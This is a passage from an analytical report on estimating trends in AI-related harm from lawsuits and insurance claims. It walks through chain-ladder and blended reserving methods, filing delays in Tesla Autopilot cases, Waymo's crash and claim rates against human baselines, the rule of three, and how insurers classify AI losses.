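Two of the years have both a first and a second total. Together they grew from 30 suits to 90, so the first growth factor is 90 / 30 = 3.0. Only 2023 has a third total, which gives a second factor of 40 / 30 = 1.33. The analyst then fills in the gaps:

2024: 60 × 1.33 = 80

2025: 40 × 3.0 × 1.33 = 160

By this estimate, 140 suits over harms from these three years have been filed and another 140 are still to come. The unfiled suits are the incurred but not reported (IBNR) part of the count, and 120 of them concern harms from 2025.

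The correction changes the trend completely.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits to date, by year of harm | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Suits by year of filing | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Estimated final total, by year of harm | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The first row suggests that harm fell in 2025. The second suggests that it grew ninefold in two years, because suits filed in 2023 could come from only one year of harms, while suits filed in 2025 could come from three. The corrected series doubles each year. Most published counts of AI lawsuits use the filing date, so they may overstate growth in the same way, especially for products sold for only a few years.

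A few suits may be filed after the period covered by the last column. Actuaries allow for these with an extra multiplier called a tail factor. If another 10 percent of suits came in later years, the totals would be 44, 88 and 176, but the growth rate would be the same. A poor estimate of the tail would therefore distort the totals but not the trend, provided that the true tail factor stays the same from year to year.

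### When lawyers file faster

The estimate of 160 is correct only if lawyers had filed a quarter of the suits over 2025 harms by the end of that year, as they had for 2023. If they had instead filed half, because they could adapt complaints that other firms had already written, the true total for 2025 would be 80, the same as for 2024. The chain-ladder method would then have produced a false doubling of harm.

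Insurers can make the same mistake. *A new perspective from a Dirichlet model for forecasting outstanding liabilities* (2019) points out that the method is valid only if an insurer's operations are stable. Friedland shows how to check this, using an example in which managers tell the actuary that they now settle claims faster. The actuary divides the number of closed claims by the number reported, comparing accident years at the same age. After 12 months, this ratio was 12 to 15 percent for accidents from 2002 to 2005 and 21 to 28 percent for accidents from 2006 to 2008, which confirms what the managers said.

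An analyst of AI lawsuits can do something similar by grouping harms by quarter and comparing the number of suits filed within three months of the harm with the number filed within six. If the three-month count rises as a share of the six-month count from one quarter to the next, lawyers are probably filing faster. The change may affect only some suits. Friedland notes that insurers can usually speed up simple, cheap claims but have less control over complicated ones, and lawyers may likewise find it easier to speed up suits that copy an earlier complaint.

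Rapid growth in a product's use can cause a subtler error, which Bornhuetter and Ferguson's *The Actuary and IBNR* discussed for insurance policies in 1972. Most of the year's harms happen in its last few months, and few of those reach a court by 31 December. The growth factors allow for this if use keeps growing at the same pace. If growth slows, the next year's first count will be more complete than usual, and the method will overestimate that year's total. Grouping harms by month or quarter largely avoids the problem.

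Combining different kinds of harm can distort the estimate even if lawyers file suits over each kind as quickly as before. Suppose that 60 percent of suits over car crashes arrive in the year of the harm, but only 10 percent of suits over hiring software. If one year's harms eventually produce 50 suits of each kind, 35 of the 100 arrive in the first year, so the first-year count is multiplied by 2.86 to estimate the total. If the next year's harms eventually produce 100 crash suits and 50 hiring suits, the first-year count is 65. Multiplying it by 2.86 gives 186 suits instead of the true 150, while estimating each kind separately would give the correct total.

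But an analyst who splits the data too finely will have too few suits in each group to estimate anything. Bornhuetter and Ferguson quote the actuary Longley-Cook, who compared this to slicing a cake in several directions at once and getting "a useless collection of crumbs".

### Blending in a prior estimate

The method named after Bornhuetter and Ferguson relies less on the latest count. The analyst first makes a prior estimate of the year's final total from other information, then uses it only for the suits that have not arrived:

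Estimated total = suits to date + prior estimate × share still to come

Share still to come = 1 − 1 / growth factor to the final total

Suppose that use of the AI systems in the example rose by 25 percent in 2025. If harm rose in proportion, the 80 suits estimated for 2024 would give a prior estimate of 100 for 2025. The growth factor from the first count to the final total is 3.0 × 1.33, or about 4, so 75 percent of the prior estimate, or 75 suits, is still to come. Adding these to the 40 suits already counted gives an estimated total of 115.

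The result is a weighted average that gives 25 percent of the weight to the chain-ladder estimate of 160 and 75 percent to the prior estimate of 100. As more suits arrive, the chain-ladder estimate gets more weight. For 2024, three-quarters of the suits have already been filed, so any prior estimate between 60 and 100 gives a total between 75 and 85.

The advantage is clearest when data are scarce. Ten extra suits filed by one law firm in the last week of December would have raised the chain-ladder estimate by 40, to 200, but the blended estimate by only ten, to 125. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended using expected losses, as the blended method does, for volatile or new kinds of insurance and whenever the actuary is in doubt. Most kinds of AI harm are new and produce few suits, so this advice seems to favour the blended method for the most recent year or two.

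The blended estimate only partly corrects for faster filing. Actuaries often use the chain-ladder factors to estimate the share of claims still to come, according to *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022), so an error in those factors affects both methods. If half of the 2025 suits had already been filed, the true total would be 80. The blended estimate of 115 would still be too high, though much closer than the chain-ladder estimate of 160. Correcting the share to 50 percent would lower the blended estimate to 90.

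The method also has a drawback that matters more for a warning system than for an insurer. Of the 115 suits, 75 come from the assumption that harm rose only in line with use. If the systems had become more dangerous and the true total were 160, the blended estimate would hide most of the change the analyst was looking for. An insurer can accept this because it mainly needs to set aside a sensible amount. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised choosing a high expected loss when the figure is uncertain, which is prudent for a company that has to pay claims but would bias an indicator upward.

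It is therefore best to publish both estimates for recent years. A large gap between them is worth investigating because it could reflect more harm per use, faster filing or chance.

By spring, new filings could give the analyst a fairly good idea of whether the chain-ladder estimate is right or half of the suits had already arrived. On the chain-ladder estimate, the 2025 total should grow from 40 to 120 during 2026, which means 80 new suits. Bornhuetter and Ferguson suggested that, without better data, an insurer might expect about 40 percent of the coming year's growth in the first three months, which would be 32 suits by the end of March. If half of the suits had already arrived, at most 40 would be left, and the same timing would bring no more than 16 by then.

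### How wide the range should be

The estimate of 160 suits for 2025 is uncertain because the number still to come depends partly on chance and the estimated growth factors may be wrong. If the analyst knew that 120 more suits were expected, and they arrived independently, chance alone would put the final total between about 140 and 180. But the growth factors come from a few dozen suits, and the first count of 40 could easily have been 30 or 50. Allowing for this widens the 95 percent range to roughly 105 to 250. The range for 2024 is about 65 to 105.

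The growth between the two years is easier to estimate than these ranges suggest, because the second factor, 1.33, multiplies both totals and cancels out. The 95 percent range for growth in the underlying rate is about 1.2 to 3.3 times. The data are good evidence that harm rose but only weak evidence that it doubled.

All of these ranges assume a steady filing pattern. The next table drops that assumption and holds the 2024 total at 80.

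| Share of 2025 suits filed by the end of 2025 | Estimated total for 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2.5 times |
| 25%, as in earlier years | 160 | 2 times |
| 33% | 120 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 80 | No change |

For a new type of AI lawsuit, this second kind of uncertainty is probably more important, and a statistical formula will not measure it. An analyst could report that the 2025 total is about 160 (range 105 to 250) if the old pattern held, but 80 if half the suits had already been filed.

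### Delays in three real cases

The cases below concern a person's death, injury or financial loss that the plaintiff blamed on an AI system. Each has a public date of harm and ended in a decision, verdict or settlement by November 2026. Other cases would qualify, so the table illustrates how much delays vary but is too incomplete to give an average delay. The filing dates are accurate only to the year, and those for the Tesla suits come from the federal case numbers.

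| | Date of harm | Filed | First outcome | Harm to filing | Harm to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | 11 November 2022 | 2023 | Decision, 14 February 2024 | 2 to 14 months | 15 months |
| *Mendoza v. Tesla* | 18 February 2023 | 2024 | Settlement, reported 2 September 2026 | 10 to 22 months | 42 months |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 25 April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict, 1 August 2025 | 20 to 32 months | 75 months |

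The small-claims tribunal was much faster than the federal courts, so a series that mixes the two will contain harms of very different ages. Requiring cases to have an outcome also leaves out slow cases about recent harms. If a crash in 2024 took as long to reach a verdict as the one in *Benavides*, it would not qualify until 2030.

*Benavides* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, where George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the verdict in two consolidated suits came to $243 million. The jury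 assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee. Punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate the victims, made up $200 million of the award.

The case was still pending in August 2026, according to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page maintained by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla's appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argued only against the punitive damages. If the court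 removed those entirely, $43 million would remain.

An index of payouts by verdict year would show a huge jump in 2025 because of a crash in 2019. It is better to enter the award under 2019 and mark it as provisional. Delays this long also occur outside AI. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

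The outcome of *Mendoza* added little to the public record. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot, and called the product's name "plausibly misleading". The case settled about sixteen months later on undisclosed terms, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

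### When the system has already changed

By the time a court decides a case, the company may have replaced the system. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing AI agents, deploying them and learning from their use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Their estimate is rough, and fast turnover favours the test-based pricing they recommend. If the estimate is right, about two AI cycles would pass during a delay as long as *Moffatt*'s and about nine during one as long as *Benavides*'s. A verdict that arrives after 75 months could therefore be out of date for a chatbot, even if it would still be current for a conventional car.

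Lawsuits can increase even after a company withdraws a dangerous system. Suppose the company in the worked example withdrew its system at the end of 2025 and all harm stopped. On the chain-ladder estimates, people would still file 100 suits in 2026, up from 90 the year before, and another 40 in 2027. Someone who counted suits by filing date would wrongly conclude that harm peaked in 2026, after it had stopped. Analysts should therefore record which version of a system each suit concerns and, if possible, when the company withdrew it.

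Some systems are easier to withdraw than others. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch off an old model, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Cars stay in use even longer, and the Tesla in *Mendoza* was a 2014 model that crashed in 2023. Tesla fitted another generation of equipment, Hardware 3, from early 2019 to early 2023, and in April 2026 Elon Musk acknowledged that the millions of cars built with it could not drive without human supervision, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports. A case about that equipment could be relevant for many years, although software updates may have changed how the cars behave.

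Old cases can also stay useful when the same mistake recurs in newer systems. Insurers' experience with hacking offers some support for this. The technology kept changing, but EconoFact notes that as incidents accumulated, insurers got better at resolving some claims and advising customers on how to protect their systems.

To judge whether an old case still applies, an analyst can ask what change would prevent the same harm and check whether it has been made. In *Benavides*, a driver took his eyes off the road while using a system that still needed his attention. The Washington Legal Foundation says that Tesla studied how drivers used Autopilot and kept improving its warnings and safety features. An analyst could measure how long a driver can look away in a current Tesla before the car intervenes. If that time is now much shorter, the verdict is mostly evidence about older cars, but if it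 has barely changed, the 2019 crash is still a warning about cars on sale today.

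## From counts to rates and costs

The number of people using AI systems keeps changing, so a count of lawsuits or claims cannot show whether the systems are getting safer, even if it allows for selection and delay. Suppose that 50 people sue over a chatbot in one year and 100 in the next, while its users grow from 400 million to 1 billion. Suits per 100 million users fall by a fifth, from 12.5 to 10, even though the number of suits doubles.

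A raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how often each use causes harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out. An analyst can separate them by adding use to the earlier correction for selection:

Growth in harm per user = growth in lawsuits ÷ growth in users ÷ growth in the share of harms that become lawsuits

If victims in this example also became 1.5 times as likely to sue, harm per user fell by almost half, to 0.53 times its earlier level (2 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 1.5), even though lawsuits over the chatbot doubled that year.

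### Choosing a denominator

The number of users is the easiest denominator to find for a chatbot, but there are others, and they rarely grow at the same pace. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Denominator | Growth | Change in the rate of suits | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million to 1 billion | 12.5 to 10 per 100 million (down 20%) | Developers, when they choose to |
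| Conversations | 100 billion to 400 billion | 0.5 to 0.25 per billion (down 50%) | Developers, occasionally |
| Tasks that agents complete | 1 billion to 10 billion | 50 to 10 per billion (down 80%) | Hardly anyone |
| Revenue | $10 billion to $16 billion | 5 to 6.25 per $1 billion (up 25%) | Listed companies, in their accounts |

The rate per dollar rises because this developer cut its prices while people used the product more. Someone who wants to show that AI is becoming safer, or more dangerous, can probably find a denominator that gives that result, so it is best to choose the denominator before seeing the rates.

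The best denominator is usually the activity that creates the risk. For a wrong answer about furniture cover, that is a conversation. For an agent that deletes a company's files, it is a task, although tasks can range from a two-minute search to a day of programming. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so the number of users or hours of use would suit it better. Revenue is a poor measure of use, but insurers often base liability premiums on it because companies already have to calculate it.

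The lawsuits and the denominator must also cover the same people and the same period. Most counts of AI lawsuits cover American courts, while developers tend to announce worldwide users. If all the suits were American and the chatbot's American users grew only from 100 million to 130 million, the rate rose from 50 to 77 suits per 100 million American users. If all 100 suits in the second year concerned harms from the first, the analyst should divide them by the first year's 400 million users, which gives 25 per 100 million instead of 10.

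Trout and colleagues tried to estimate an incident rate for AI as a whole by building one index of use and another of incidents. They found that use was rising substantially faster than incidents, even when they varied their assumptions. They call the incident index very noisy because it combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits. The usage index relies mostly on consumer products, although their report is mainly about businesses and agents. Incidents per use may well have fallen overall, but the huge growth in chatbot use could easily hide a rise in harm from business agents.

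Sometimes nobody measures how much a tool is used. Abraham and colleagues needed a denominator for deepfakes, so they used GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. They added up the stars for eight major deepfake projects and halved each star's weight every two years to allow for tools that people had stopped using. This measure is ingenious but weak, because stars reflect programmers' interest, and someone who makes deepfakes with a phone app may never visit GitHub.

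### Liability claims against Waymo

The data on self-driving cars are much better. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has worked since 2022 with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Waymo (2023) announced the pair's first results, which covered 3.8 million miles driven in San Francisco and Phoenix without a human at the wheel. Nobody had made a bodily injury claim, and property damage claims were much less frequent than for human drivers.

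In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. They divided third-party liability claims by miles driven and compared this rate with the rate for human drivers, adjusted by postcode to the areas where Waymo operated. A second baseline included only people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking.

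| | Claims against Waymo | Claims expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Reduction compared with the newest cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 90% |

The expected numbers are calculated from the percentages. Because there were only two claims, Waymo's true injury rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent below the human rate. Even a 71 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

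Both injury claims were still open when the study came out, so Waymo might have ended up paying nothing on either. Other people hurt shortly before the study ended may not have claimed yet. Two late claims would have lowered the reduction in injury claims from 92 to 84 percent. Older human claims have had more time to arrive, so an analyst should compare claims of the same age or estimate the late ones with a method such as chain-ladder.

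Liability claims usefully leave out many crashes that someone else caused. If a driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. But insurers sometimes pay for reasons that have little to do with responsibility, which is why Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, who co-wrote the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric". Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, Swiss Re was its partner, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because claims files are private.

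### An outside check

Waymo now reports more than ten times as many miles, with 271.3 million driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every company running highly automated cars. Those reports include minor bumps that human drivers would not report, so the researchers read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met that standard,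 even with doubtful cases included. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06.

Their yearly figures are a real example of a count and a rate moving in opposite directions.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported | 16 | 47 |
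| Crashes per million miles | 1.75 | 1.18 |

Waymo drove more than four times as far, so the number of crashes nearly tripled even though the rate fell by a third. The fall in the rate is small enough to be due to chance, but the data don't support concluding from the crash reports that the cars had become three times as dangerous.

The check is only partly independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. The 141 crashes that Teoh and colleagues attribute to Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, therefore cannot be converted into a comparable rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types at all companies with the mix among human drivers. This can show, for example, that a company has an unusually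 large share of collisions at junctions, but the mix would not change if crashes of every type doubled.

In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable. The new threshold is closer to the one for police reports, which will make comparisons with human drivers easier. But a drop in reports after that date could come entirely from the new rule.

### Choosing a human baseline

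Human drivers have from 1 to 65 crashes or claims per million miles, depending on which drivers and events an analyst counts. The highest figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, described in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

| What counts | Human rate per million miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury claims where Waymo operated | About 1 | Implied by Di Lillo and colleagues |
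| Police-reported injury crashes in four urban areas | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Injury crashes, adjusted for unreported ones and for where Waymo drives | 3.77 | Waymo |
| All police-reported crashes in four urban areas | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |
| All crashes by San Francisco ride-hail drivers | 65 | *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* |

A company could make its cars look very safe by comparing its own injury crashes with the last row. Less obvious choices of baseline also matter. In San Francisco, the human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data and 6.71 in Waymo's. The periods differ, but two adjustments probably explain most of the gap. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars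 drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, because busy streets are harder to drive on, but it also makes the baseline change between releases. Across all cities, the human injury rate was 3.91 in Waymo's previous release, three months earlier. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate is 76 percent below the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data and 90 percent below it in Waymo's own.

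For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, Waymo's rate was 35 percent below the human rate in San Francisco and 76 percent below it in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible for the gap. Reporting rules do differ between the two states, as drivers had to report damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

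Crash rates can also mislead when they count different things. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make its cars look almost 80 percent worse than they are.

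As the Streetsblog headline implies, the average human is also a low standard. The baseline includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. It is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but a court needs a higher standard when asking whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

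Waymo's injury rate compares more favorably with the human rate because some of its cars were empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81 percent of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. If crashes involving the empty cars had injured people as often as those involving occupied cars, the number with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, and the rate would still have been about two-thirds below the human rate.

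### Why cars are easier to measure than chatbots

The Waymo studies were possible because Waymo logs every mile, nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and insurers and police have recorded human crashes for decades. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's 64 crash involvements with more than 900,000 involving human drivers.

Chatbots lack these advantages or have them to a lesser degree. Developers log conversations but seldom publish the totals. A removals company can usually run a chatbot without insuring against its mistakes. Nobody knows how often human staff give customers wrong information about their contracts, so even an accurately measured chatbot error rate could not be compared with a human one.

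Even with good data, an insurer can struggle to apply the record to a new city or a new version of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, of which more than 90 percent were in three metropolitan areas. Actuaries commonly deal with thin data by blending a city's own record with the average:

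Estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

The credibility weight, Z, ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with the amount of data. In Jang's model it was between 0.12 and 0.46 for the four cities, so the average across cities had more than half the weight in every estimate. The method normally assumes that the risk stays roughly constant, and Jang notes that each software release can change that risk abruptly. An analyst who keeps miles from before a major release in the denominator may get a rate that doesn't describe the current system.

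Changes in who is liable could also distort the claims record. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) reports that some people in the industry expect responsibility for crashes to move from drivers to fleet managers and manufacturers. Victims would then bring more product liability claims and fewer motor claims, so an analyst who followed only motor insurance would see fewer claims even if crashes had not declined.

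### What few or no claims prove

An insurer that has sold AI cover for a year or two may not have received a single claim. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each policy-year has the same independent chance p of a claim, the chance of seeing none in n policy-years is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

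By the rule of three, an insurer with no claims in 1,000 policy-years could still face a true rate of about 0.3 percent a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 policy-years without a claim.

Waymo's early record is a good test of the rule of three. The company had no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, so the true rate could have been as high as 3 / 3.8, or 0.79 per million miles, only a little below the human rate of about 1. The next study found two claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million, so the true rate was above zero but far below that upper limit.

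Deaths are rarer, so comparing death rates requires many more miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles, also acknowledged that zero or low counts "only provide performance bounds". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

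The rule can understate the risk from AI because it assumes that claims are independent. If 1,000 companies use the same model, one bad update could lead to claims from many of them in the same week. A year without claims from these companies is therefore closer to one test of the model than to 1,000. The rule also doesn't account for losses below the retention, which may never reach the insurer.

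### When one loss dominates the average

In a claim rate, an $812 award counts as much as a wrongful-death verdict, so an indicator also needs a measure of severity. The average loss can be a bad measure. If AI caused 100 losses in a year, 99 of $100,000 and one of $1.5 billion, the average would be about $15 million, although no loss was near that size. The median, or middle value, would be $100,000.

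Now suppose there are 150 losses the next year, each of $100,000. Losses have become 50 percent more frequent, but their total cost has fallen by 99 percent, from $1.51 billion to $15 million. Anyone who followed only the total would miss the rise, so frequency and severity need separate series.

Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In an extreme case, losses above $1 million are a tenth as common as losses above $100,000, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common again, and so on. Each tenfold range of sizes then adds about the same amount to total losses. The average never settles, because a longer record will eventually contain a loss large enough to raise it again. A few years of AI claims could therefore badly underestimate the true average, and a single large claim could then make severity seem to have risen sharply.

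Actuaries often limit this effect by capping each loss. With a cap of $1 million, the average in the example is $109,000 in the first year and $100,000 in the second. An analyst can publish the capped average with the median and list each loss above the cap so that readers can see what caused it.

The size of a payment also depends on the law. Most of the *Benavides* verdict was punitive damages, which would have been zero if the jury had found only ordinary negligence in the same crash. Insurers call it "social inflation" when claim costs rise faster than general prices, partly because of larger verdicts. PropertyCasualty360 expects new limits on lawsuits in states such as Florida and Georgia to slow it. Average payouts there could fall even if AI systems injured people just as badly.

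Anthropic's copyright settlement shows that an AI company can make a huge payment without any system failure. The company, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had downloaded pirated books, and the settlement received final court approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. The authors sued over how Anthropic had obtained their books, not over wrong answers from Claude.

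Anthropic's copyright settlement covered roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work when the copying was wilful, so Anthropic faced between $375 million and $75 billion in damages if it lost. Those figures would have been the same however safe or reliable the model was.

The settlement also shows how much severity depends on the unit. An analyst could record it as one loss of $1.5 billion, which would make AI litigation look rare and catastrophic, or as 500,000 losses of $3,000, which would make AI litigation look common and cheap. The total is the same either way, but a series that switches between the two would be useless for measuring a trend.

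## Reading insurers' loss records

An insurer's file on a harm usually starts earlier than the public file on a lawsuit over it, which begins with the complaint and often ends with a note that the parties settled. The insurer's file also usually shows how much was paid and what the investigators found. Claim files would therefore be the better raw material for an indicator of AI failures if outsiders could read them and insurers recorded when AI was involved, but at present neither is generally true.

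### What a claim file contains

In the removals case, the insurer opened its file in June 2025, when the lawyer's letter arrived. But many claims-made policies let a policyholder report an event that might lead to a claim, so that the current policy covers any claim that follows. If the company had reported the customer's complaint in April, the insurer would have had a dated record nine months before the lawsuit.

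The file also shows how the insurer's estimate of the loss changed. Suppose the insurer set aside a reserve of $5,000 in June, raised it to $20,000 in August after an investigator read the chat log, and paid $15,000 on top of the company's $25,000 retention. The August increase is a sign of a serious claim, and it came five months before the lawsuit. But reserves are judgments, and an insurer that tells its staff to be more cautious will raise them on every open claim at once.

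Insurers' claim files list payments to the victim separately from payments to lawyers. If a company fought a case and won, the court record would show a victory for the defendant, while the insurer's file might show $50,000 in legal costs. The files also cover the many claims that settle for modest sums before anyone sues. Losses below the retention, the amount the policyholder must cover before the insurer pays, may be missing from both the claim files and court records.

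An insurer's investigators can interview staff and read logs that would reach a court only if the other side demanded them. But they work for the insurer, which needs to know who must pay. Once it has established, for example, that a removals company's chatbot misled a customer and that the company is responsible, it has little reason to find out which model the chatbot used, or whether the mistake came from the model or from an outdated page it had been given.

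### Which policy pays for an AI loss

AI losses are spread across nearly every kind of business insurance. The table lists seven such losses, with the most likely policy for each and a label that a claims handler could reasonably give it without mentioning AI.

| Loss | Likely policy | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misinforms a customer about a contract | Professional liability, also called professional indemnity or errors and omissions (E&O) | Wrong advice |
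| A coding agent deletes a software company's databases | Cyber for the company's own loss, technology E&O for its customers' claims | System failure |
| A driver-assistance system misses a vehicle in a lorry's blind spot | Product liability for the manufacturer, motor for the lorry's owner | Collision |
| Executives exaggerate what their company's AI can do, and the share price falls | Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Misleading statement |
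| A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian | General liability | Bodily injury |
| Hiring software rejects older applicants | Employment practices liability | Age discrimination |
| An employee sends money to criminals after a deepfake video call | Crime | Payment fraud |

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted live databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million to a deepfake call in 2024, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube expects crimes like this to stay mostly under cyber and crime policies, alongside many similar frauds committed without AI.

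A single event can also produce several claim files, because it can trigger several policies at the same time, as the insurer Chubb warns in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a company might claim on its cyber policy for restoring the data and on its E&O policy when customers demand compensation. If the agent's developer also faces a claim, a third file opens, possibly at another insurer, and anyone adding up files would count one failure three times.

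Insurers wrote most of these policies before businesses used AI widely, so any cover for AI losses is usually "silent", meaning the policy doesn't mention them. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, insurance professionals complained that the wording seemed meant for "a pre-AI world" (*Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’*). Gallagher's reinsurance arm compares this to "silent cyber" (*Gallagher Re*, 2026). In 2017 the NotPetya malware wrecked computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Someone who looked only at cyber policies would have missed one of the largest cyber losses ever. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, later required its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

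Under silent coverage, neither side gains anything by establishing that AI was involved if the policy pays either way. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, points out that a broad AI exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim because an AI tool played some part, even if human error was mainly to blame. An exclusion therefore gives the insurer a reason to look for AI involvement and the policyholder a reason not to mention it. The number of files that mention AI could jump in the year an insurer adopts an exclusion, even though it pays for fewer AI losses.

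Claims handlers normally choose a cause of loss from a list that predates AI systems. According to Hinton, the German insurer Allianz has identified two further difficulties. Employees use public AI tools without permission, so their employer may not know that AI contributed to a mistake. Some losses also fit two categories, such as those from a facial recognition tool that violates someone's privacy. General Motors had the same problem with its ignition switch reports, which it filed under engines, electrics and steering.

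Better coding of claims would raise an insurer's count of AI claims even if harm stayed the same. Suppose AI contributes to 110 of an insurer's 5,000 claims each year, and staff label 10 of those 110 as AI claims. If the insurer adds a tick box for AI to the form and staff then label 50, the count rises fivefold with no change in harm. Allianz has set up a centre for AI claims and is building a way to track them by cause across all its kinds of insurance, so its count is likely to rise soon even if AI systems become no more dangerous.

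### What insurers have seen so far

Allianz has published the most direct evidence from claim files. Its *AI Risk* (July 2026) reported a limited number of clearly confirmed AI losses and a large "grey area" in which AI had probably played a part but nobody could prove it. Allianz's commercial insurance arm published a longer report in November. On current claims data, AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to the press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026).

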